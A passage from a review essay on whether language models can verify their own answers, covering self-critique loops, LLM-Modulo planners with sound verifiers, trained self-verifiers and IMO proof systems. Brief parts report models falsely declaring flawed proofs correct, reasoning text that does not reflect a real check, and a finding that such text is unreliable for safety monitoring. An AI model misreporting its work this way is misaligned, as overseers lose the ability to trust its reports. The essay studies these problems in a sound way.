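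Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts on a mixture of correct answers, answers with a single planted error, random answers and answers from GPT-4 itself. The rates from this test can go into the acceptance formula from the first section, with the single-answer score as p. The last two columns compare the predicted score after up to 15 independent draws with the actual score of the self-critique loop. All figures are percentages.

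| Task | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Single answer (p) | Predicted accuracy of accepted answers | Predicted score, 15 draws | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3 | 10.4 | 5 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| Graph coloring | 4.2 | 6.5 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5 | 18.6 | 40 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 0 |

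(The Blocksworld rates are less certain than the others. The paper reports 71.8% correct verdicts, its error counts imply 82.4%, and a breakdown in its appendix implies 85.4%.)

In graph coloring, GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colorings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Because it accepted correct colorings at a lower rate than wrong ones, filtering by its verdicts would reduce the share of correct colorings. With only five acceptances of correct colorings, the true rates might be equal, but even then filtering would not help. GPT-4 rejected so many colorings because it typically invented an edge between two vertices of the same color, which it did in its critiques of 72 of 100 correct colorings. In Mystery Blocksworld, it accepted correct plans at nearly six times the rate of wrong ones, but it approved so few plans of any kind that almost every run would have ended without an approval.

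The Game of 24 is the puzzle. The formula predicts a rise from 5% to 26%, and the score went down.

Part of the explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had a 5% chance of success on each draw, 15 draws with a sound verifier would solve 54% of them, but they solved 28%. (For graph coloring, the same calculation gives 93%, but the actual figure was 40%.) Most of the Game of 24 problems must therefore have been nearly out of GPT-4's reach, and on those every acceptance is false. If all the correct draws came from 28% of the problems, the predicted score would fall from 26% to about 17%.

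The measured f is also too favorable, because planted and random errors are easier to spot than the errors GPT-4 makes. The counts in the appendix imply that GPT-4 accepted about 10% of the prepared wrong expressions but 25 of 71 wrong expressions of its own, or 35%. In Blocksworld it accepted 11% of the prepared wrong plans and 17 of 45 of its own, or 38%. GPT-4's mistakes may be closer to correct answers than random ones are, so the gap need not mean that it favors its own work. Even among the prepared plans, it accepted 30% of those in which the fault was an impossible action. With the rates for GPT-4's own expressions, the prediction for the Game of 24 falls to about 10%.

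The remaining gap, between 10% and 3%, could be partly chance. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and the inputs to the calculation also come from small samples. Misleading feedback probably contributes too. One critique in the Game of 24 gives the correct expression as (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53. And when the rounds run out, the last attempt is the one scored, even if the checker rejected a correct one earlier.

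### Is checking easier than solving?

People who are optimistic about self-critique often argue from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Solutions to graph coloring, like those to factoring and SAT, are quick to check but appear hard to find. If checking is also easier than solving for language models, a model that often fails to solve a problem might still judge solutions reliably.

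Stechly and colleagues argue that the computation required by the best procedure for a task doesn't affect how well a language model does it. In their view, models like GPT-4 mostly perform approximate retrieval, reproducing and adapting text that resembles their training data instead of carrying out a procedure. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, add that there is no reason to expect a model to produce accurate critiques unless its training data included corrections as well as correct answers. They also observe that a model spends the same time on each word however hard the question is, whereas a reasoning procedure would usually need more time for harder questions.

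Their best evidence is a pair of Blocksworld tasks with exactly the same complexity. GPT-4 solved 40% of the first and 4% of the second. When checking plans, it accepted 85% of the correct ones in the first task and 3% in the second. Blocksworld isn't hard for an algorithm, which can quickly decide whether a plan exists. GPT-4's results depended much more on familiar wording than on complexity.

Still, calling complexity theory "irrelevant" goes too far. It establishes only that a short checking procedure exists, not that a particular model will follow it, but a model may do so if it has room to write out the steps. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict in the Game of 24, its accuracy as a checker rose from 87% to 98.8%, and it accepted 6 of 3,071 wrong expressions. The self-critique loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%, compared with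 38% for a sound verifier that named the error. The same model solved only 5% of the problems in a single answer. Checking was therefore much easier than solving in this task, although the longer verdicts took 17 times as many words and more than doubled the cost of checking.

Step-by-step checking did not have the same effect on the other tasks. The loop scored 53% instead of 55% in Blocksworld, and 5% instead of 0% in Mystery Blocksworld. In graph coloring, GPT-4 now accepted 40% of correct colorings and 11% of wrong ones, but the loop's score fell from 2% to 0%. At those rates, GPT-4 should have accepted about six correct first colorings. The rates measured on the prepared mixture evidently did not hold for the colorings GPT-4 checked in the loop.

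Kambhampati makes a related point in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) about where self-critique seems to succeed. Nobody can write a sound verifier for a good essay, so it is easy to mistake a model for as reasonable a critic as any. In other reported successes, a simulator did the checking in the background. This explains how false claims of self-correction can survive, but it shows only that critiques of essays are hard to evaluate, not that they are worthless.

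### The LLM-Modulo design

If a model guesses well and checks badly, the natural remedy is to let it guess and have something else check. This is the idea of LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed as a general design for planning systems. (The name borrows from a family of logic solvers that combine a search program with specialized checkers.)

A run starts with the problem description, which the user may complete with the model's help. The model then proposes a plan. Each checker, or "critic", may need the plan in its own format, so the model also translates it. A syntax checker can inspect the translation. Hard critics then test the plan's correctness, for example whether each action's preconditions hold, the timetable works and the plan stays within budget. VAL, a simulator or a set of program tests can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics, which may be language models,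 judge style or the user's preferences.

If every hard critic approves the plan, the system outputs it. Otherwise a controller merges the critics' objections into one prompt and sends it to the model to get another plan. The prompt may include only the fact that the plan was rejected, or it may include one error or all of them. The controller may also try to steer the model towards a different kind of plan.

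People take part only outside this loop. An expert helps write the domain description once per domain, and the user clarifies the goal once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues avoid having people prompt the model repeatedly, because it would take too much of their time and because someone who knows the answer and keeps asking until it appears has done part of the work. The second problem is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

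The design's soundness comes from the hard critics, so whatever it outputs is correct by their rules, even if the model is poor. With a poor model, the design loses completeness, the ability to find a plan whenever one exists. In tests with GPT-4 and VAL, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a delivery task. In Mystery Blocksworld it solved about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything usable.

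The loop is an inefficient way to solve Blocksworld problems, which Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solves in about a tenth of a second. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that using a solver, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude more efficient. Their case for the loop rests on problems that people cannot state in a form a solver accepts, but whose solutions they can partly check. A language model can propose a plan for almost anything, and separate critics are easier to combine than separate solvers. Programming, where tests are common but general solvers are not, is the clearest example.

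### Where no complete verifier exists

The guarantee is also weaker on those same problems. In Kambhampati and colleagues' example of a real task, NASA mission planning, human and automated critics each examine a plan from their own perspective and can at most issue a "no objection" certificate. If the critics for power and antenna time find no conflict and no critic checks temperature, a plan that overheats an instrument will pass. The system is then sound only with respect to the faults someone thought to check for, not the task as a whole.

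Kambhampati and colleagues built such a set of critics for travel planning. The critics checked plans against the requirements of a benchmark of travel requests, including the user's budget and common-sense rules such as visiting a variety of attractions. The best prompting method had given GPT-3.5-Turbo a success rate of 0.7% on this benchmark, and ten rounds of feedback from the critics raised it roughly sixfold. The model listed the kinds of critic needed, with light human supervision, and wrote the code for several.

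This is a useful division of labor, but it makes the checker depend on the language model again. A missing rule or a bug in a critic, or in a domain description that a model helped write, can cause a false acceptance that the loop cannot detect. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret because the critics apply the benchmark's own scoring rules. If the first prompt left out some of the common-sense rules, part of the improvement comes from telling the model what the task was. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in Self-Refine's writing task.

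Another limit is that even a perfect plan checker, such as an error-free VAL, can reject every plan it receives without establishing that no valid plan exists. That matters when the desired answer is negative, for instance when a security team wants to know that no sequence of actions lets an attacker into a network. A complete planner can establish this by searching all the possibilities, while a loop of guesses and checks would run out of rounds without an answer.

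### Reasoning models in the same loop

GPT-4's failures might have been peculiar to models that answer without extended reasoning. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, within weeks of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, while no earlier model had exceeded 63%. On Mystery Blocksworld it solved 52.8%, where earlier models had stayed below 5%, and on a version with random strings for names it still solved 37.3%. The smaller o1-mini solved 96% of graph coloring problems from the collection on which GPT-4 had scored 16%. That is more than twice what GPT-4 achieved with a sound verifier and 25 attempts, so in this case a better generator raised the score more than a better checker did.

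The group therefore described o1 as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrieval of earlier models, but found that its accuracy dropped steeply on larger problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the o1 models into a loop with sound verifiers, most scores rose sharply. The loops ran for 4 to 15 rounds, and the figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Problems | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with verifier | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with verifier |
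|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.6 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a grid) | 12.7 | 43.6 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 64.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| Travel planning | 10.0 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 41.1 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4.0 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The stronger model gained more from the verifier in every task except graph coloring, where it had less room to improve. This is consistent with the fact that a sound verifier can only select from what the model produces. For the same reason, Sokoban and trip planning remained mostly unsolved.

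In this experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues did not test o1 as the checker of its own plans, so the results show that a sound verifier helps a reasoning model, but they do not show that such a model checks plans badly. They also did not repeat the test with unchanged prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

They found, however, that o1-preview was weak at recognizing impossible problems, a task closely related to checking. They made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognized 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. With random names, it recognized 16% of the impossible problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

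On calendar scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, solved 97% for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds with a sound verifier, and every schedule it delivered had passed verification.

All these models are old now, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can solve. The group's later argument depends less on scores. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of reasoning models to how developers train them. The model produces many solutions to practice problems, an outside verifier marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In their description, this compiles the verifier's signal into the model, so that the testing half of generate-and-test moves into the generator. On this account, the progress of reasoning models also comes from sound verifiers, which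 are used during training instead of when the model answers.

This does not mean that the model has acquired a sound verifier of its own. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against treating a phrase such as "let me check" as evidence that the model checked anything. They trained small models on mazes, each paired with the steps that a standard search algorithm takes to solve it. The models often reached the correct path after invalid steps. When the training data paired each maze with the steps for a different maze, accuracy stayed as high or rose. In a separate experiment, people were more likely to accept a model's wrong answers when they saw its reasoning or a summary of it.

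The result shows that a model can produce convincing steps without a correct answer, or the reverse, so the steps cannot replace a check of the answer. It does not show that the reasoning of large models is generally empty, since small models trained on mazes are very different from a commercial system. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that relying on reasoning text for monitoring in safety-critical settings is unwise. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that trust in a solution should come from verifying the solution itself.

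*interwhen* (2026) extends LLM-Modulo by running the verifier while the model is still reasoning. Whenever the model reaches a natural break, such as a new paragraph or the words "But wait", a program extracts the facts the verifier needs, such as the current position in a maze. If some are missing, the verifier returns "unknown" and the model continues. If the verifier finds an error, the system deletes everything after the break and restarts from there with the verifier's feedback. This can catch a mistake before the model builds on it. But the verifier checks only the extracted facts, so an extraction error can hide a mistake or make a correct step look wrong.

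By 2026, the disagreement had narrowed to how useful a checker without guarantees is. Kambhampati and colleagues had already conceded in a 2024 footnote that a model could be trained to verify plans if soundness was not required. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a language model criticizes plans and has them revised. Its critic reached up to 90% recall (the share of relevant cases it found) and 100% precision (the share of its findings that were right), and 96.5% of the action sequences settled within three rounds. But the survey also notes that a model that can write an unsafe plan can justify it when asked to criticize it. High rates on a test set do not rule out such an error on the next plan, while for Blocksworld a program like VAL comes very close to ruling it out. Where no such program exists, measured rates may be all there is, and a 2025 planning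 result suggests that newer models can reach useful rates without outside help.

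## The case that a model can learn to check itself

A model with room to write out its steps can in principle carry out VAL's checks itself, using only the two PDDL files and the plan. Supporters of self-checking therefore blame the failures of 2023 and 2024 on prompts that asked vaguely for problems and on training that rewarded good answers but not accurate verdicts on them. Their case matters most where no program can do the checking, as with proofs in ordinary English, which only a person or a model can check.

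### A critic that simulates the plan

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with models from October 2024. The model receives the domain file, the problem and usually 16 solved examples, and writes a plan. A second prompt then asks the same model to check the plan. The loop stops if the model approves. Otherwise, the plan and its critique are added to the prompt for the next attempt, along with all earlier failures, for up to ten revisions. In some runs, the model critiques each plan five times and the most common verdict is used. VAL scores the final plan but is not used in the loop.

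The critique prompt contains the domain file and three numbered instructions for each action: find its preconditions in the file, check whether they hold, then apply the action and write out the resulting state. The model must not skip any step, and must finish by declaring the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal. It thus produces much the same trace a person would write by hand.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In the last column, VAL replaces the model as the checker. (Bohnet and colleagues call this sound verifier an oracle.)

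| Problems | First plan | Self-critique | Self-critique, five votes | VAL as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | – | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | – | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | – | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid (a robot, rooms and keys) | 57.7 | 75.2 | – | 79.8 |
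| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | – | 52.3 |

With five votes, self-critique achieved 95% of VAL's gain on the smaller Blocksworld problems, and a single critique did as well on the easier Logistics problems. The share fell to 63% on Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks and to 30% on the harder Mini-Grid problems. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 27B did not benefit.

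Gemini scored 37.8% on Mystery Blocksworld when it checked its own plans, and it did no better when VAL checked them. The low score therefore reflects Gemini's inability to produce valid plans for most of these problems rather than a failure of self-checking. Unlike GPT-4, Gemini coped with the misleading names when acting as a critic, probably because the domain file specified exactly what each action required.

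### Taking the prompt apart

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Bohnet and colleagues removed its elements one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The prompt in each of the last three rows also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Critique prompt | First plan (%) | Final plan (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, 8 sample critiques, five votes | 57.1 | 84.6 | 14,000 |
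| Full prompt, 8 sample critiques | 56.2 | 79.7 | 6,300 |
| Full prompt, no samples | 55.7 | 79.5 | 6,100 |
| No domain file | 56.0 | 74.4 | 5,800 |
| No numbered steps | 55.2 | 64.0 | 4,100 |
| No "verify each action" | 56.1 | 57.5 | 3,400 |

The last prompt still asks for a careful evaluation with step-by-step reasoning, but this general instruction gained only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The model did better with a procedure that made it write down the state after every action, so that each check only required comparing a few facts with text it had just written.

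Judging by the call counts, the weakest prompt seems to have failed by accepting wrong plans. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so the full prompt without samples produced about 3,050 plans for the 1,000 problems. The model rejected about 2,050 of them, and 205 final plans were wrong. False rejections were very rare, so nearly all the rejected plans must have been wrong, and the model therefore accepted roughly 9% of wrong plans. With the weakest prompt, the same estimate is nearly 40%.

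The choice of notation also mattered. When Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the earlier planning studies, which described the problems in English, self-critique raised its score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With PDDL and step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised the score from 39.2% to 65.0%. A newer model therefore doesn't fully explain the better results.

This success depends on correct rules. Removing the domain file lowered the score by only five points, but Blocksworld is so common in textbooks that Gemini probably already knew its rules. In a new domain the rules would have to come from the file, and the procedure cannot detect errors in it. A critic that followed its instructions exactly and used Ewing and Greenwald's faulty Blocksworld file would approve stacking a block on itself, as VAL does.

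### False acceptances and a missing comparison

Most of the remaining errors were false acceptances. Even a 9% false acceptance rate is a serious problem in a loop, because the critic can make this mistake on every wrong plan. If a hard problem leads to ten wrong plans and the errors are independent, the critic has about a 61% chance of accepting at least one. Using five votes helped, but it more than doubled the number of calls.

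The critiques also contain errors that don't show in the verdicts. In a run that Bohnet and colleagues print, the first plan fails at step 9, which calls for picking up block 2 from underneath block 3. The critique identifies this failure correctly but also says that block 2 is not on the table, although step 4 put it there. The last critique reaches the right verdict, even though one of its written states lists block 3 as both clear and not clear.

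The method had some outside help, since the group had the model generate the eight sample critiques but kept only those whose verdicts agreed with a validator. This screening can't explain much of the gain, because the prompt without samples did almost as well.

Bohnet and colleagues did not compare the loop with plain resampling using the same amount of compute. The critic's verdicts very likely account for some of the improvement, since a majority vote over 15 plans had barely helped GPT-4. But using the critic only to filter fresh plans, without passing its critiques back to the generator, might have worked equally well, and nobody has tested that in this setting.

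A weak first prompt inflates some of the gains on another set of small tests, each with 21 problems. In the Movie domain, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 100%, but an earlier step-by-step prompt had already reached 100% without critique.

### Training a model to revise

Nobody knows a general procedure for checking solutions to mathematics problems that could be described in a prompt, so researchers have tried to train models to check their own work instead. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after being asked to look for a mistake.

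Training a model to imitate examples of successful corrections worked poorly, for two reasons. The model learned to correct the old mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it made after training. It also learned to change very little, which was a safe strategy. In one version, the second answer was never better or worse than the first.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, the model earns its reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents it from putting all its effort into the first answer and then repeating it. In the second stage both answers count, and the second carries a bonus of

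α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a mistake earns the bonus, spoiling a right answer costs the same amount, and leaving an answer unchanged earns no bonus.

After SCoRe training, the model's first answer was right on 60.0% of the problems and its second on 64.4%. The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second improved from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

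The result was different on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved by 12.2 points between attempts, compared with 3.0 before training, and most of that improvement came from additional corrections.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling at the same number of responses, which many studies don't do. Sampling 32 independent solutions per mathematics problem and taking a vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and letting the model revise each one raised it by 10.5. Revision was therefore a better use of the 32 responses, at least for a model trained to revise.

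During training, the model gets outside information through the reward, which depends on the known answer or on a set of program tests. Once trained, it works without either, but the method only suits subjects where someone can supply one of them for training. The training also covered only one revision.

### Rewarding the verdict instead of the answer

Training can also directly reward a model for judging its own answers correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some small Qwen2.5 models with rewards for solving mathematics problems, and others with rewards only for judging whether their own solutions were right. Reference answers determined the reward in both cases. For the judging task, each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by approving everything.

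They then asked the models to judge another model's solutions. The figures show how often the verdict was right, in percent.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. That fits the results for the two smaller models, but the largest model improved at checking almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging.

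More surprisingly, training the models to judge solutions also taught them to solve problems. Across six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% after training only as a judge and 38.9% after training only as a solver, and the judge's solutions were about a quarter as long. But a judge that is right 70% of the time is still a poor filter. Adding the smallest model's own verdicts to a majority vote raised its scores by 0 to 3.4 points on four tests, and the largest gain amounts to one question out of 30. All the models are small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues did not test planning or other subjects.

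### Proofs that no program reads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, is a harder test. Each of its six problems requires a full proof worth up to seven points, and a correct final answer with faulty reasoning earns little. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) did no training and had one model write a solution, review and improve it, and then check it under a new prompt in the role of a strict examiner.

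The examiner must check every step without trying to repair anything. It sorts faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification, where the claim may be true but the proof is incomplete. An optional further pass removes invented faults from the list before the model revises its solution. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times.

The system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose its best, human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 32% of the points, Grok-4 21% and GPT-5 38%. The comparison is tilted in the system's favor because Huang and Yang don't say how many times they ran it. Their evidence for the IMO result is the proofs, which they print in full but without marks from outside graders. MathArena later ran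 the published code on a new contest for university students, and it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Part of this gain may come from the additional reasoning that a review allows. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning per response, and its first drafts nearly always reached that limit. A review gives it a second allowance. The system receives little outside information apart from the grading standard in the prompt. Its first solutions to two problems used hints, one of which was to try mathematical induction, but it later solved both without hints. Huang and Yang report that the examiner seldom misses a critical error, but they give no error rates. All three models failed on the sixth problem.

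### Teaching a model to admit its errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the same task in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians first scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier model then earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. However, the verifier could still earn this reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but reported a fault that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and the group used those scores to train a "meta-verifier", which judges whether the reported faults are real. Including its judgement in the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

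When Shao and colleagues asked the proof generator to assess its own work in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons).

A worthless proof scores 0 if the model falsely claims success, and 0.24 if it accurately admits failure and gives sound reasons. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The scoring therefore rewards honesty, but it rewards finding and fixing the fault much more.

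In the mode that uses the most compute, the final model starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Experts judged that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Solutions to both contests may have been online before DeepSeek trained the model.

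The outside information comes from the mathematicians' scores, but automatic labels replaced these completely in the last two rounds of training. The system labelled a proof as flawed if enough critiques found a fault and the meta-verifications confirmed it, and as correct if no fault was confirmed. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. If both the verifier and the meta-verifier overlooked a type of error, the system would label a proof containing only that error as correct, and further training would reinforce the mistake.

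### A test with official graders

The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 Olympiad, where official graders marked the work. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system based on NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system used no proof checker or other tools. Three versions of the model wrote proofs: the general release, one trained on worked examples, and one further trained by reinforcement learning. The two specially trained versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts gave it full marks.

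The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It accepted proofs for four problems, and the graders gave all four full marks. On the other two problems it found no proof that passed every check before the time limit, so it submitted its best attempts and received one point for each. Its verdicts on whole proofs were therefore right in all six cases, though six is a small sample. It was less accurate about partial credit. It estimated its total at about 32 points because it overestimated the two failed attempts, and a jury of three models from other companies also overestimated them.

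Moshkov and colleagues also examined 300 proofs of practice problems. The first two numeric columns give their error rates as acceptance rates, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Checker | Correct proofs accepted (%) | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Accepted proofs that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 verdicts | 77.2 | 31.6 | 63 |
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 35.8 | 12.4 | 67 |
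| Worked-examples version, 8 of 8 | 30.9 | 4.5 | 83 |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 18.7 | 1.1 | 92 |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 40.6 | 17.0 | 62 |

The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. This is acceptable because a rejected proof stays available for revision. Requiring unanimity brings the false acceptance rate close to that of a sound verifier, but cannot reduce it to zero. One of the two wrong proofs that passed has an explicit counterexample, yet all three versions gave it full marks in every one of their eight checks. (The standard here is the jury of models, not human graders, and the sample contains an unusually large share of difficult cases.)

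The practice problems also show that extra sampling alone achieves little. Raising the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem increased its total score from the jury from 135 to 139 out of 210. After eight rounds of checking and revising, the same version scored 180, although it could make up to 1,024 attempts per problem in the process.

This system learned its standards partly from another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the worked examples, including more than 236,000 examples of verification. Moshkov and colleagues also dropped DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment. A generator evidently doesn't need that reward if separate calls check its proofs.

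### Checking in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models do some of this checking before they give an answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to search responses to mathematics problems for cases where a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Each of six standard models did this in at most 44 of 4,800 responses. They found between 622 and 755 such cases for each of four reasoning models.

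Most corrections followed a visible sign of trouble, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the reasoning models, 22% to 35% of corrections began without one, when the model questioned an earlier step. Such doubts can be useful because a wrong solution may be internally consistent and show no sign of error. On average, though, only 24% of the unprompted doubts arose in reasoning that was wrong.

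To test whether the doubt itself helps, Kim and colleagues took failed responses from two standard models, cut them off at various points and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failed responses then led to the right answer. Restarting without the phrase also rescued some responses cut early, but almost none cut 90% of the way through. The phrase doesn't identify the error, so the model must have been able to find it with what it already had. However, the researchers added the phrase only to responses they knew to be wrong. This is a mild form of oracle feedback, and it means the experiment can't show how many right answers the phrase would have spoiled.

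### Naming the wrong step

Doubt is more useful if the model can identify the step that caused the problem. GPT-4 did this poorly in tests by Tyen and colleagues. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, made the task easier by changing the format of the solution. The model writes one step at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If it judges the answer wrong, it gives the number of the first faulty step. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

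Samanta and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. When a solution was divided into numbered steps, the models went back far enough to remove the first error in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when the same solution was continuous text. Three Claude models located the errors used as the reference, and they did not always agree. Going back far enough made a successful correction 2.7 times as likely. When the answer key determined which solutions needed correction, the method improved results by 15% to 31%.

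Without the key, the models had to judge for themselves which answers were wrong. They flagged 76% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. After revision, they had corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By Zhang's formula for the value of a revision, rates like these raise accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers are right.

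The verdicts also became less reliable in later rounds, at least for right answers. This is partly because the right answers that a model recognizes leave the loop, while those it tends to misjudge remain. Samanta and colleagues got better results by passing the model's explanation of the error to the next attempt. This nearly doubled the improvement for the two GPT-OSS models, whose verdicts were the most reliable, but smaller models had trouble using the explanations.

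## The case for using a different model as the checker

Repeating a check helps little if every attempt misses the same error, as all of the NVIDIA models' checks did with one wrong proof. Supporters of cross-model checking argue that a model misses its own mistake for much the same reason it made the mistake, and that a model with different training is less likely to share the misunderstanding.

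### What a second checker can remove

Suppose a generator produces 100 wrong outputs and a checker misses 20 of them. A second checker with the same 20% miss rate then examines those 20. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, it misses 4 of them. If both checkers miss the same outputs, all 20 get through.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Let q be the miss rate of each checker and c the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of wrong outputs that gets past both checkers is

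q² + c × q(1 − q).

If each checker accepts 20% of wrong outputs (q = 0.2), about 7 of the 100 wrong outputs pass both checkers when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and 12 pass when it is 0.5. At 0.5, the second checker catches half as many wrong outputs as it would if its errors were independent of the first's. Adding a second checker also means rejecting more correct outputs. If each checker independently accepts 90% of them, only 81% pass both.

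When a model checks its own work, the errors that remain are those it failed to notice while writing, so the model may miss them much more often than it misses errors in general.

### Thirty-seven models check one another

Lu and colleagues, who defined verifier gain, used it to compare models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They tested 37 openly available models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other 21 have had post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The main comparison covers the 21 post-trained models, which come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

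The models answered questions from nine benchmarks. Two consist of mathematics problems, four test general or academic knowledge, and three contain computer-generated puzzles: small SAT formulas, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, and products of two four-by-four matrices. The checker received a question and a proposed answer, reasoned step by step, and judged whether the answer was correct.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements. For each of 144 generator-checker pairs, they resampled answers until the checker accepted one, for up to ten attempts. The improvement in accuracy tracked the predicted gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

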